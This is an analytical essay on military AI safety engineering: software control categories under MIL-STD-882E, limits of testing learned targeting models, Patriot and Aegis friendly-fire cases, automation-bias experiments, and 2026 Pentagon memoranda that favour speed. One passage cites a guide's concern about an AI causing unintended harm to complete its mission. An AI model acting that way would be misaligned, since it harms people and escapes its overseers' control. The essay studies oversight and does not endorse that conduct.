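Engineers can estimate how often a fuze fails from the records of similar fuzes. The 2012 standard acknowledges that they cannot do this for software, which is usually written for one application. It therefore has them combine the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has, and the result sets how thoroughly they must examine it. For software whose errors could kill, the requirements are:

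| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of intervention in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
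| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards in either case | The same without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor informs safety decisions | None |

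This seems to confirm a common suspicion that software which only influences a decision gets lighter scrutiny than software which acts, even when people rarely overrule it. Suppose a program puts 100 wrong buildings on a target list and officers catch five of them, so 95 are hit. If the program had ordered the strikes itself, all 100 would have been hit. Yet the program that only lists targets would not have its design and code analysed if its developers classed it as Influential. The standard does not take into account how often officers reject the program's targets.

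On a closer reading, the program does not belong in category 4. That category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible hazards. It also assumes that the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap, but an officer must reject a wrongly chosen building to save the people in it. Category 3 fits better, but only if there are several independent safeguards. An officer who sees only the program's output is hardly independent. Without such safeguards, the nearest match is category 2, which requires as much work as category 1.

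The suspicion is right about the label but mostly wrong about the text behind it. However, the text is inconsistent, because the standard's table sets a level of work for Influential software with Catastrophic hazards, a combination its definitions seem to rule out. A programme short of time can cite that row. A drafter could settle the matter by requiring a test of the safeguard, in which testers slip known errors into the target list during exercises and count how many the staff catch. Until the staff catch a stated share, the engineers would have to treat the program as if it acted alone.

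The 2012 standard does not define the phrase "control entity" in category 3. In the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a control entity can be a human or software. Engineers who read the two documents together could therefore give two programs the lighter scrutiny of category 3 when one completes the other's command to fire and no person takes part. Replacing "control entity" with "person" in the standard would prevent this.

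A change in doctrine can move software into a different category even if its code stays the same. A program that engineers assessed as an adviser would be in category 2 if a new doctrine let it initiate actions while people only monitored them, as in the targeting doctrine that NDTV described. It would be in category 1 if those people had no time to intervene. The standard requires the managing office to consider changes of mission, but this covers a new doctrine only if someone recognises it as a change of mission.

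### What learning changes

Engineers can complete the strictest level of safety work for ordinary software, though it is demanding. They read the code and test whether each condition in its logic affects the outcome as it should. A neural network's behaviour comes mainly from numerical weights acquired in training, so reading the surrounding code explains little. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, concluded that engineers probably could not complete this level for a learned function whose errors might kill.

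The 2012 standard handles incomplete work fairly well. If the work required at the strictest level is unfinished, the engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk. If no amount of money can produce the missing analysis, the manager has to ask for acceptance, so a senior official must consider the weapon however well it did in trials.

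Trials cannot easily replace the analysis, because fatal errors are too rare to count. If a munition makes no errors in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 launches without an error, the rate could still be 1%. To show by launching munitions that a fatal error is Improbable, they would need about three million launches without one. Simulation can supply that many trials, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the war. If the developers retrain the model, the earlier trials do not establish the new version's error rate.

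Even a well-measured error rate holds only for conditions like those in the trials. The hypothetical munition made wrong choices 2% of the time on its test range. It might make them 10% of the time over farmland at harvest, with tractors under tarpaulins and families riding on trailers. If the operator's performance did not change, there would be one fatal error in every 100 launches instead of one in 500. Another thousand launches on the same test range would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate over farmland.

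Learned errors also repeat, because every munition with the same software version is likely to misread the same tarpaulin in much the same way. Failures from random fuze defects are scattered over different places and months. With learned errors, the average could still be ten fatal errors in 5,000 launches, but all ten might happen in one farming district in a week, before anyone had diagnosed the first. Both patterns would get the same rating in the matrix. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first would not help much, since both would tend to make the same mistake, so engineers should not count the copy as one of the independent safeguards that category 3 requires.

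All this assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) cites the US aviation regulator's distinction between "learned AI", which is fixed after training, and "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official accepts a risk for a documented configuration of the system. A weapon that keeps learning will depart from that configuration, perhaps within hours. The simplest rule is to forbid learning in the field and treat each retrained model as a new configuration.

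### Attempts to adapt the method

The 2021 guide on unmanned systems keeps the standard's procedure and definition of safety, and adds recommendations for managing, operating and designing such systems. Besides breakdowns, its listed concerns include self-learning systems, misplaced trust between people and machines, and an AI that causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. The recommendations are not requirements, but programmes should document any departure from them, and the official who accepts the risk should approve any risk this adds. The guide does not override Directive 3000.09.

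Nagy and Sivapragasam, both navy engineers, published their work in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. They invented a practice system in which two robots carry hazardous packages through a town and must reach one recipient at the same moment, a task that resembles aiming two missiles at one target. Other people in the town look similar in profile to the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. Each robot recognises the recipient with a neural network trained largely on synthetic images.

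The researchers found that the existing method still worked for identifying which functions matter to safety, but not for examining the learned ones. They propose a simple test to identify the learned functions. A function needs extra examination if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the situations it will encounter. The developers must then explain why conventional code would not be enough and why the function has to be autonomous. They must also explain how corrupted inputs would affect the model and whether its training data resemble the conditions of use.

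Their main advice is to give learned software less control by adding a person or a conventional program that can check it. Moving a function whose errors could kill to category 3 removes the requirement for a code analysis that nobody can complete, and so removes the automatic High rating. The lower rating is justified if the check is truly independent, because the weapon is then safer. But if the check is an operator who approves nearly everything, the learned software is as dangerous as before, and a less senior official may accept the risk. Following this advice therefore makes it more important to measure how many errors the operator catches.

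The Army's aviation and missile safety office has gone further by counting noncombatants among the people who have something to lose when it assesses drones launched from aircraft. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, explained that the office certifies equipment as safe for soldiers when they use it as intended, but for these drones it has started to analyse the whole operation. It was also rewriting its software safety policy for AI. Its concerns include whether training covers the situations that matter for safety, how far developers may trim a trained model, and whether they keep the training and testing models independent. Units that receive an AI system would become responsible for monitoring it.

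The Pentagon's newest software rule, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any change that an AI writes to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This helps with ordinary code, but a reviewer can't read a network's weights in the same way. The rule also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software. With a similar record for every learned function in a weapon, investigators could identify which other weapons had the same fault.

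### Starting from the losses

Mutuel's office recommends supplementing the standard with system-theoretic process analysis, a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An engineer who follows MIL-STD-882E usually looks for conditions that could cause a mishap and estimates their probability. Leveson's method begins with the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could bring them about. Applied to the invented munition, it has four steps:

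1. The analysts list the losses with those who would suffer them or can speak for them. These might be a dead soldier, a dead bystander and a failed mission.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The commander directs the operator, the operator directs the software and the software steers the munition, while video and reports travel back the other way.
3. They consider how each command could be unsafe. The operator might not abort when a bus drives up to the target, or might abort when the munition is above a school and has nowhere safe to fall. The abort could come too late. The permission to search could also last too long, so that the munition is still hunting after the enemy has left.
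4. They work out why each of these might happen. Perhaps the video arrives two seconds late, or the operator is watching four munitions, or training has taught operators to trust the software's label.

None of the causes in the last step requires a part to break. This is the method's main advantage for learned software, which may run exactly as built and still pick the wrong vehicle. The analysis also produces requirements that engineers can test, such as a maximum video delay beyond which the munition must not attack. Mutuel reported that applying the method to the Army's future helicopters had revealed missing connections between systems and generated new test cases.

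The method does not produce a probability, so by itself it can't place a hazard in the matrix or determine who must sign. Its results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. Mutuel's list of people with something to lose includes commanders, pilot instructors and noncombatants, but a team of officers and engineers has to represent the noncombatants, and another team could leave them out. The Army office maps the method's results onto the standard's existing steps. Mutuel called such analyses an avenue and "not a complete solution", which seems right. A rule could require Leveson's method for finding hazards and keep the matrix for deciding how senior the signing official must be.

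### Have AI developers lowered the bar?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers are undoing this tradition while appearing to join it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

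No public body has set such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own standards. They accuse developers of using the terms of safety engineering but changing what they mean. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk has to be set before the argument is made. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to help set that level, which lets the developer choose the standard its own product must meet.

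They make a similar complaint about tests of a model's general abilities. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, so a good score on puzzles should not count as evidence that a model can select targets. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI for military use, for evaluating general capabilities when it could have applied existing defence methods. They contrast this with the integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. The 10% error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender would barely meet the loosest level, though the comparison is rough because Lavender was not protective equipment.

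Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weak in its account of MIL-STD-882, the standard they want to defend. They describe it as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but it allows an official to accept a High risk and sets no number of deaths that would rule a weapon out. The process for revising it has not been especially democratic either. In the foreword to the 2000 edition, the Department of Defense said that a joint government and industry team had overseen the revision, with a trade association's committee representing industry. Keeping the standard would preserve the hazard log, the analysis and the named official, which are worth having, but the public would still not have chosen a limit on risk.

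Military safety engineers give another reason for doubt. Nagy and Sivapragasam found current methods inadequate for learned functions, and Mutuel warned that existing hazard analyses may be ill suited to some AI systems. An army that applied only the old rules would be unable to complete the code analysis. But these engineers want to add to the traditional work rather than replace it with general benchmarks, so on the main complaint they are closer to Khlaaf and Myers West than to the developers.

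Researchers also disagree about whether to judge AI systems against human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Simpson and Müller made a comparison with an all-human force their first condition for accepting armed robots. The unfamiliar failures are a good reason to test for them separately, and not to accept a poor machine just because people also perform poorly. But the comparison is still useful, because an army choosing between tired gunners and an automatic interceptor needs to know which would kill fewer villagers.

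Supporters of faster adoption would answer that falling behind China is also dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West consider that claim unproven, and argue that unreliable systems would weaken the United States in any race with China. They show that developers use "safety case" and "red-teaming" in new ways, but they do not show that this led to the approval of any particular weapon.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military, reached a similar position. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the former official calls for the Pentagon to test each model statistically for each use and to stop approving models as safe in general. Unlike Khlaaf and Myers West, the article treats Directive 3000.09 as an existing benchmark. But the directive does not set a figure for "sufficient confidence",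 so somebody would still have to decide how many wrong targets in 5,000 launches are too many.

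## Air defence, friendly fire and the limits of human supervision

By the 1980s, the US Army and Navy had air-defence weapons that could fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval. Air-defence crews have had to consider ever since how often such weapons can hit the wrong target before the risk is unacceptable. No other part of the armed forces has used automatic engagement for so long. The weapons have mostly protected the people around them, but in 2003 one of them, the Patriot, killed three allied airmen within two weeks.

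### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review explained after the war, shows the crew an icon for the category it has assigned. The system also sends coded radio challenges that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF).

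In the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found that the units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth.

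In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. In findings published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, a board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed, that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and they had been trained to fire early.

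In April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the commander had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then attacked the system's radar without killing anyone.

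The Defense Science Board found several causes of the friendly fire. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed them. Patriot batteries had poor communication links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

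The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. Giving operators more control might have saved White, but it is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado's crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack.

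### Two definitions of the operator's job

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compare the Patriot with Aegis, the navy's shipborne air-defence system. The two systems give their crews nearly the same choices. The crew can identify each track themselves or let the computer do it. The computer can pick out threats for the crew to engage, or it can fire at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it.

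The Army and the Navy staffed these similar machines very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills and neglected judgment. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

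Those 12 years began with the Gulf War, which gave the Army reasons both to trust the Patriot and to fear missing an incoming missile. Crews considered its performance a success, but at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia a software fault stopped one battery from intercepting a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the congressional auditors' report on the fault.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and have no correct IFF reply, so even sailors who distrusted the equipment could be quick to fire.

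On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats, killing all 290 people aboard the plane. The crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

Lauren Kahn has described this mistake in two ways. The 2024 paper concludes that the crew did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the crew rejected the output, and treat the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. The remedies differ, since a crew that distrusts a correct display needs more confidence in it, while one that misreads it needs a clearer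 display or fewer tasks. The 2024 account seems closer to what happened, because the crew reported incorrect information rather than disputing what Aegis showed.

The comparison is good evidence that organisations can create different jobs around the same technology. It is weaker evidence about the Vincennes, because the training manual appeared three years after the shootdown. The services also had different missions. The Patriots in Iraq were deployed to stop missiles, while a warship has to identify whatever flies nearby, including airliners.

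### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

American forces lost at least five aircraft to friendly fire between December 2024 and December 2026. All the crews survived.

The first was an F/A-18F that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ship was escorting the jet's own aircraft carrier, and American forces had just fought off a barrage of Houthi drones and missiles, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea*. The Navy's investigation found that the crew had mistaken the jet for a threat and had nearly attacked a second one. *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* (Mishra, 2025) quotes the Navy's explanation, which included too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Gettysburg carries Aegis, so automation helped produce the picture on the screens, but the crew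 identified the target and launched the missile.

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That could have meant a missile battery with an automatic mode. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, then cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If they were right, a pilot fired and automatic engagement played no part. CENTCOM declined to comment on the fighter's role.

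On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is not publicly known whether automation contributed. "Incorrect targeting" is a broader term than "friendly fire" because it could also describe a strike on the wrong house. If officials file such events under the broader term, later counts of friendly-fire losses may miss them.

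The Gettysburg case, and probably the Kuwaiti one, shows that crews and pilots who control each shot still misidentify friendly forces, particularly when drones and missiles are in the air. Neither case is evidence that an automatic system would have done better.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can make a person follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Automation bias matters beyond air defence, since staff who use targeting software such as Maven also approve a machine's suggestions.

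*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest relevant experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five images, then judged ten more in seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

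People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be so, but some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also got barely half of the practice images right, about as many as they would have by guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice.

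Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain why they resisted bad advice better, but the experiment could not test this.

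Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. This count almost certainly includes trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Only about half the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all trials would otherwise mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

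A larger study used people with military experience and a more realistic system. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting program and tested it in two experiments. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

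The result is hard to reconcile with the accounts of officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Both may be accurate, because judging a few strikes in an experiment is different from judging the hundredth name of a shift. Officers who approve fewer of the program's strikes also don't necessarily catch its mistakes, since they can reject a third of the list and still approve every wrong name on it.

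Other work also suggests that people do not simply defer to AI. The Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force and found signs that they may give an AI's data no weight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, but their stated trust does not show how many errors they would catch.

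None of this tests how well people supervise an automatic interceptor. The participants received advice and chose whether to accept it, as a Patriot crew does in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode the operator has to notice an error and stop the weapon, and the West Point experiment could not measure failures to act. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, gives reason to expect such failures. It found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be least alert to errors by an interceptor that is nearly always right.

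### Ten missiles among a thousand tracks

Even an excellent machine makes many wrong attacks if real enemies are rare. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 objects, of which ten are hostile missiles and 990 are friendly or civilian aircraft. Its computer recognises 99% of the missiles and wrongly labels 1% of the aircraft as hostile. It will attack about ten missiles and ten aircraft:

*chance that a "hostile" track is hostile = (10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 990 × 0.01) = 50%*

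The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, and a pilot could truthfully complain that half of the battery's targets were aircraft.

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. That is one in 20,500, about 200 times lower than a 1% error rate, though the rate for aircraft within range was higher because many flights never came near a battery. Nearly a fifth of Patriot engagements still hit friendly aircraft, because there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

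An army can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before the battery fires, but the battery will then miss more missiles. The table below shows four settings for a hypothetical computer that gives each track a score. The scores for missiles and aircraft follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The example assumes that the computer shoots down every aircraft it attacks, each with a crew of two, and that every missile it misses kills 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did.

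| Setting | Aircraft labelled hostile | Missiles recognised | Aircraft shot down | Missiles missed | Deaths in aircraft | Deaths on the ground | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 5% | 99.9% | 50 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.4 | 99 |
| Middle | 1% | 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 94% | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Very cautious | 0.01% | 82% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 49 | 49 |

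An official who counts only deaths on the base from enemy missiles will choose the eager setting, which shoots down 40 more aircraft than the middle one to save two or three people on the ground. One who counts only unintended engagements will choose the very cautious setting, which lets nearly two missiles through. The fewest people die in total under the cautious setting. Each official could call their choice the safest, so whoever sets the threshold is also choosing a definition of safety, which engineers cannot do for them.

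The best setting depends on how many people the aircraft carry. If the 990 aircraft carried more than about 37 people each on average, as they might near a busy airport, the very cautious setting would result in the fewest deaths. A threshold that suits a desert battlefield could be disastrous beside an international air route, so a rule should require commanders to review the threshold whenever the battery moves or the air traffic changes.

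Adding an operator improves these numbers only if that person has information the computer lacks, such as the return routes of friendly aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw an icon that indicated a missile, received no IFF reply and had a poor connection to anyone with a wider view. A second person looking at the same screen would probably have agreed with them.

### When slower control costs lives

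Supporters of automatic fire reasonably argue that waiting for a person to act can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, while the ship's automatic gun was on standby. The Vincennes crew had that attack in mind a year later.

Not every missed attack supports the argument. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The Scud at Dhahran got through because of a software fault. Both cases show the harm a missed attack can do, but faster permission to fire would not have helped in either.

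The argument for automatic fire is strongest in a saturating attack, when more missiles arrive than people can deal with. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each engagement. The operator can approve only six, so the other 14 get through. At the middle setting, an automatic battery would miss an average of 0.2 missiles and, with 50 other aircraft in range, attack an average of 0.5 of those aircraft. At 28 deaths per missile, almost 400 people would die under manual control. Automatic fire would be safer during that minute even if all 50 aircraft were airliners carrying as many people as Flight 655.

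An hour later the missiles have stopped, but the 50 aircraft are still there. Automatic fire now endangers all of them without protecting anyone. Patriot crews spent most of the 2003 war in this situation, but their procedures were designed for missile attacks. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review, but the exemption does not settle when a crew should leave such a defence in automatic mode.

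A rule could allow automatic fire only while more missiles are approaching than the crew can handle, and return the battery to manual control after a few minutes unless the commander renews the permission. It would also have to account for surprise attacks, which may be over before anyone switches modes, as the Stark's crew found. The battery that killed White tracked a missile that wasn't there, so a second sensor should confirm an attack before the battery can fire by itself.

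## Who may accept the risk, and whether delay counts as a danger

An official must approve a battery for use before a crew can follow a rule about automatic fire. No battery is free of risk, so approving one includes deciding how many wrong attacks to tolerate. American officials have long had to record the danger of using a weapon, and in 2026 the Pentagon began requiring them to record the danger of waiting for it as well.

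### Who signs

The risk level from the matrix determines who has to sign to accept the risk. Conference slides from NDIA (2014), a defence-industry association, quote the Pentagon's rule of November 2013. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) now covers this part of the rules.

| Risk level | Official who accepts the risk | Formal agreement from the users' representative |
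|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, who runs buying for a whole service | Required |
| Serious | Programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Required |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager | Not required |

All three officials understand the equipment and control the money to fix it, which is a good reason to let them decide. But they are also responsible for delivering weapons, so a late programme hurts them directly, while they may never hear about a death in a foreign village.

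The programme manager must document the acceptance of the risk before exposing people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. According to other NDIA slides, each acceptance applies to a particular configuration, way of operating and environment, so one hazard may need several acceptances. An interceptor might need the programme manager's signature for firings over an empty range, and the signature of someone much more senior before it guards a base beside a village.

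Weapons safety boards examine the evidence before any official accepts the risk. The Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a rocket fired by accident on the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. The programme office submits its hazard analyses, test results and software assessments, and specialists from outside the programme question the engineers. The board then lists what they must fix before the next stage, such as live firing or use aboard ship. It can delay a programme, but the officials in the table still accept whatever risk remains. A board with this history will know a great deal about warheads, fuzes and launchers, but an interceptor that is safe to store and launch may still pick the wrong aircraft. The board therefore also needs people who understand learned software, and explicit instructions to examine target selection.

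The Department of Defense also requires reviews by an independent technical team. The acquisition executive approves its members, to keep out anyone with ties to the programme office, and the team reports directly to that executive. For a weapon with a learned model, the executive should expect the team to name the software version and describe the surroundings in which engineers tested it. The team should also report how many planted errors the operators caught, which of the safety board's findings remain open, and both the measured error rate and the highest rate that the trials cannot rule out.

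### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy that changed the basis for these decisions (Department of War, 2026). He ordered all the department's components to become an "AI-first" fighting force and, under the heading "Speed Wins", told them to work on the principle that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

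Hegseth did not define "alignment". In a passage about adopting models quickly, the word most naturally has the meaning AI developers give it, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intended. The memorandum included no estimate of either risk. The sentence is defensible as a general attitude, because an army that waits for a perfect model will never use one. But it does not help in deciding about a particular weapon, because it applies equally to a program that schedules lorry repairs and a munition that picks its own targets.

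The memorandum is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, software-security approvals, and test, evaluation and certification, among other things. Read literally, that means removing whatever delays testing, perhaps by paying for more test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is one of the obstacles. A programme manager under pressure will probably read it the second way.

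The memorandum lets a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the research office waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The risk-acceptance levels, the system-safety standard and Directive 3000.09 are Pentagon policy, not statute, and the memorandum makes no exception for safety rules. It does not explain how the board's power fits with the directive, which lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review. The Pentagon must by law report waivers of the directive to Congress, but that law would not apply if the board waived some other safety rule.

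Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A risk acceptance covers only one configuration, so each new model in a weapon would need its own. If a team ran ten realistic trials a day for those 30 days and saw no errors, it could rule out only error rates above 1%. But the old model keeps making mistakes while the team tests the new one, so a slow update can also cause harm.

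The strategy's measures cover how fast projects deploy, how many people use a system and what it does for the mission. The unclassified text contains no measure of errors or civilian harm. The Department of War also required anyone who denied its chief AI office's request for data to justify the denial to the research under secretary within seven days, but did not require those who released data to justify the release.

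### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth applied the same approach to a particular class of equipment on 28 September, in a five-page memorandum on defences against small drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials who review such equipment must treat delay as an operational risk. The Pentagon's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer and a summary by ExecutiveGov set out the main rules:

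- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use other services' and agencies' clearances and test data to speed up comparable decisions.
- If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval, and troops can use the system while staff finish the longer documentation.
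- An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defence secretary's office.

Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, does not need extensive review. According to the release, the memorandum does not change the rules for operating these defences.

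The corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections removed a deputy general counsel from the process, along with a line under which that lawyer's office would help coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's General Counsel, now through the task force's own legal adviser.

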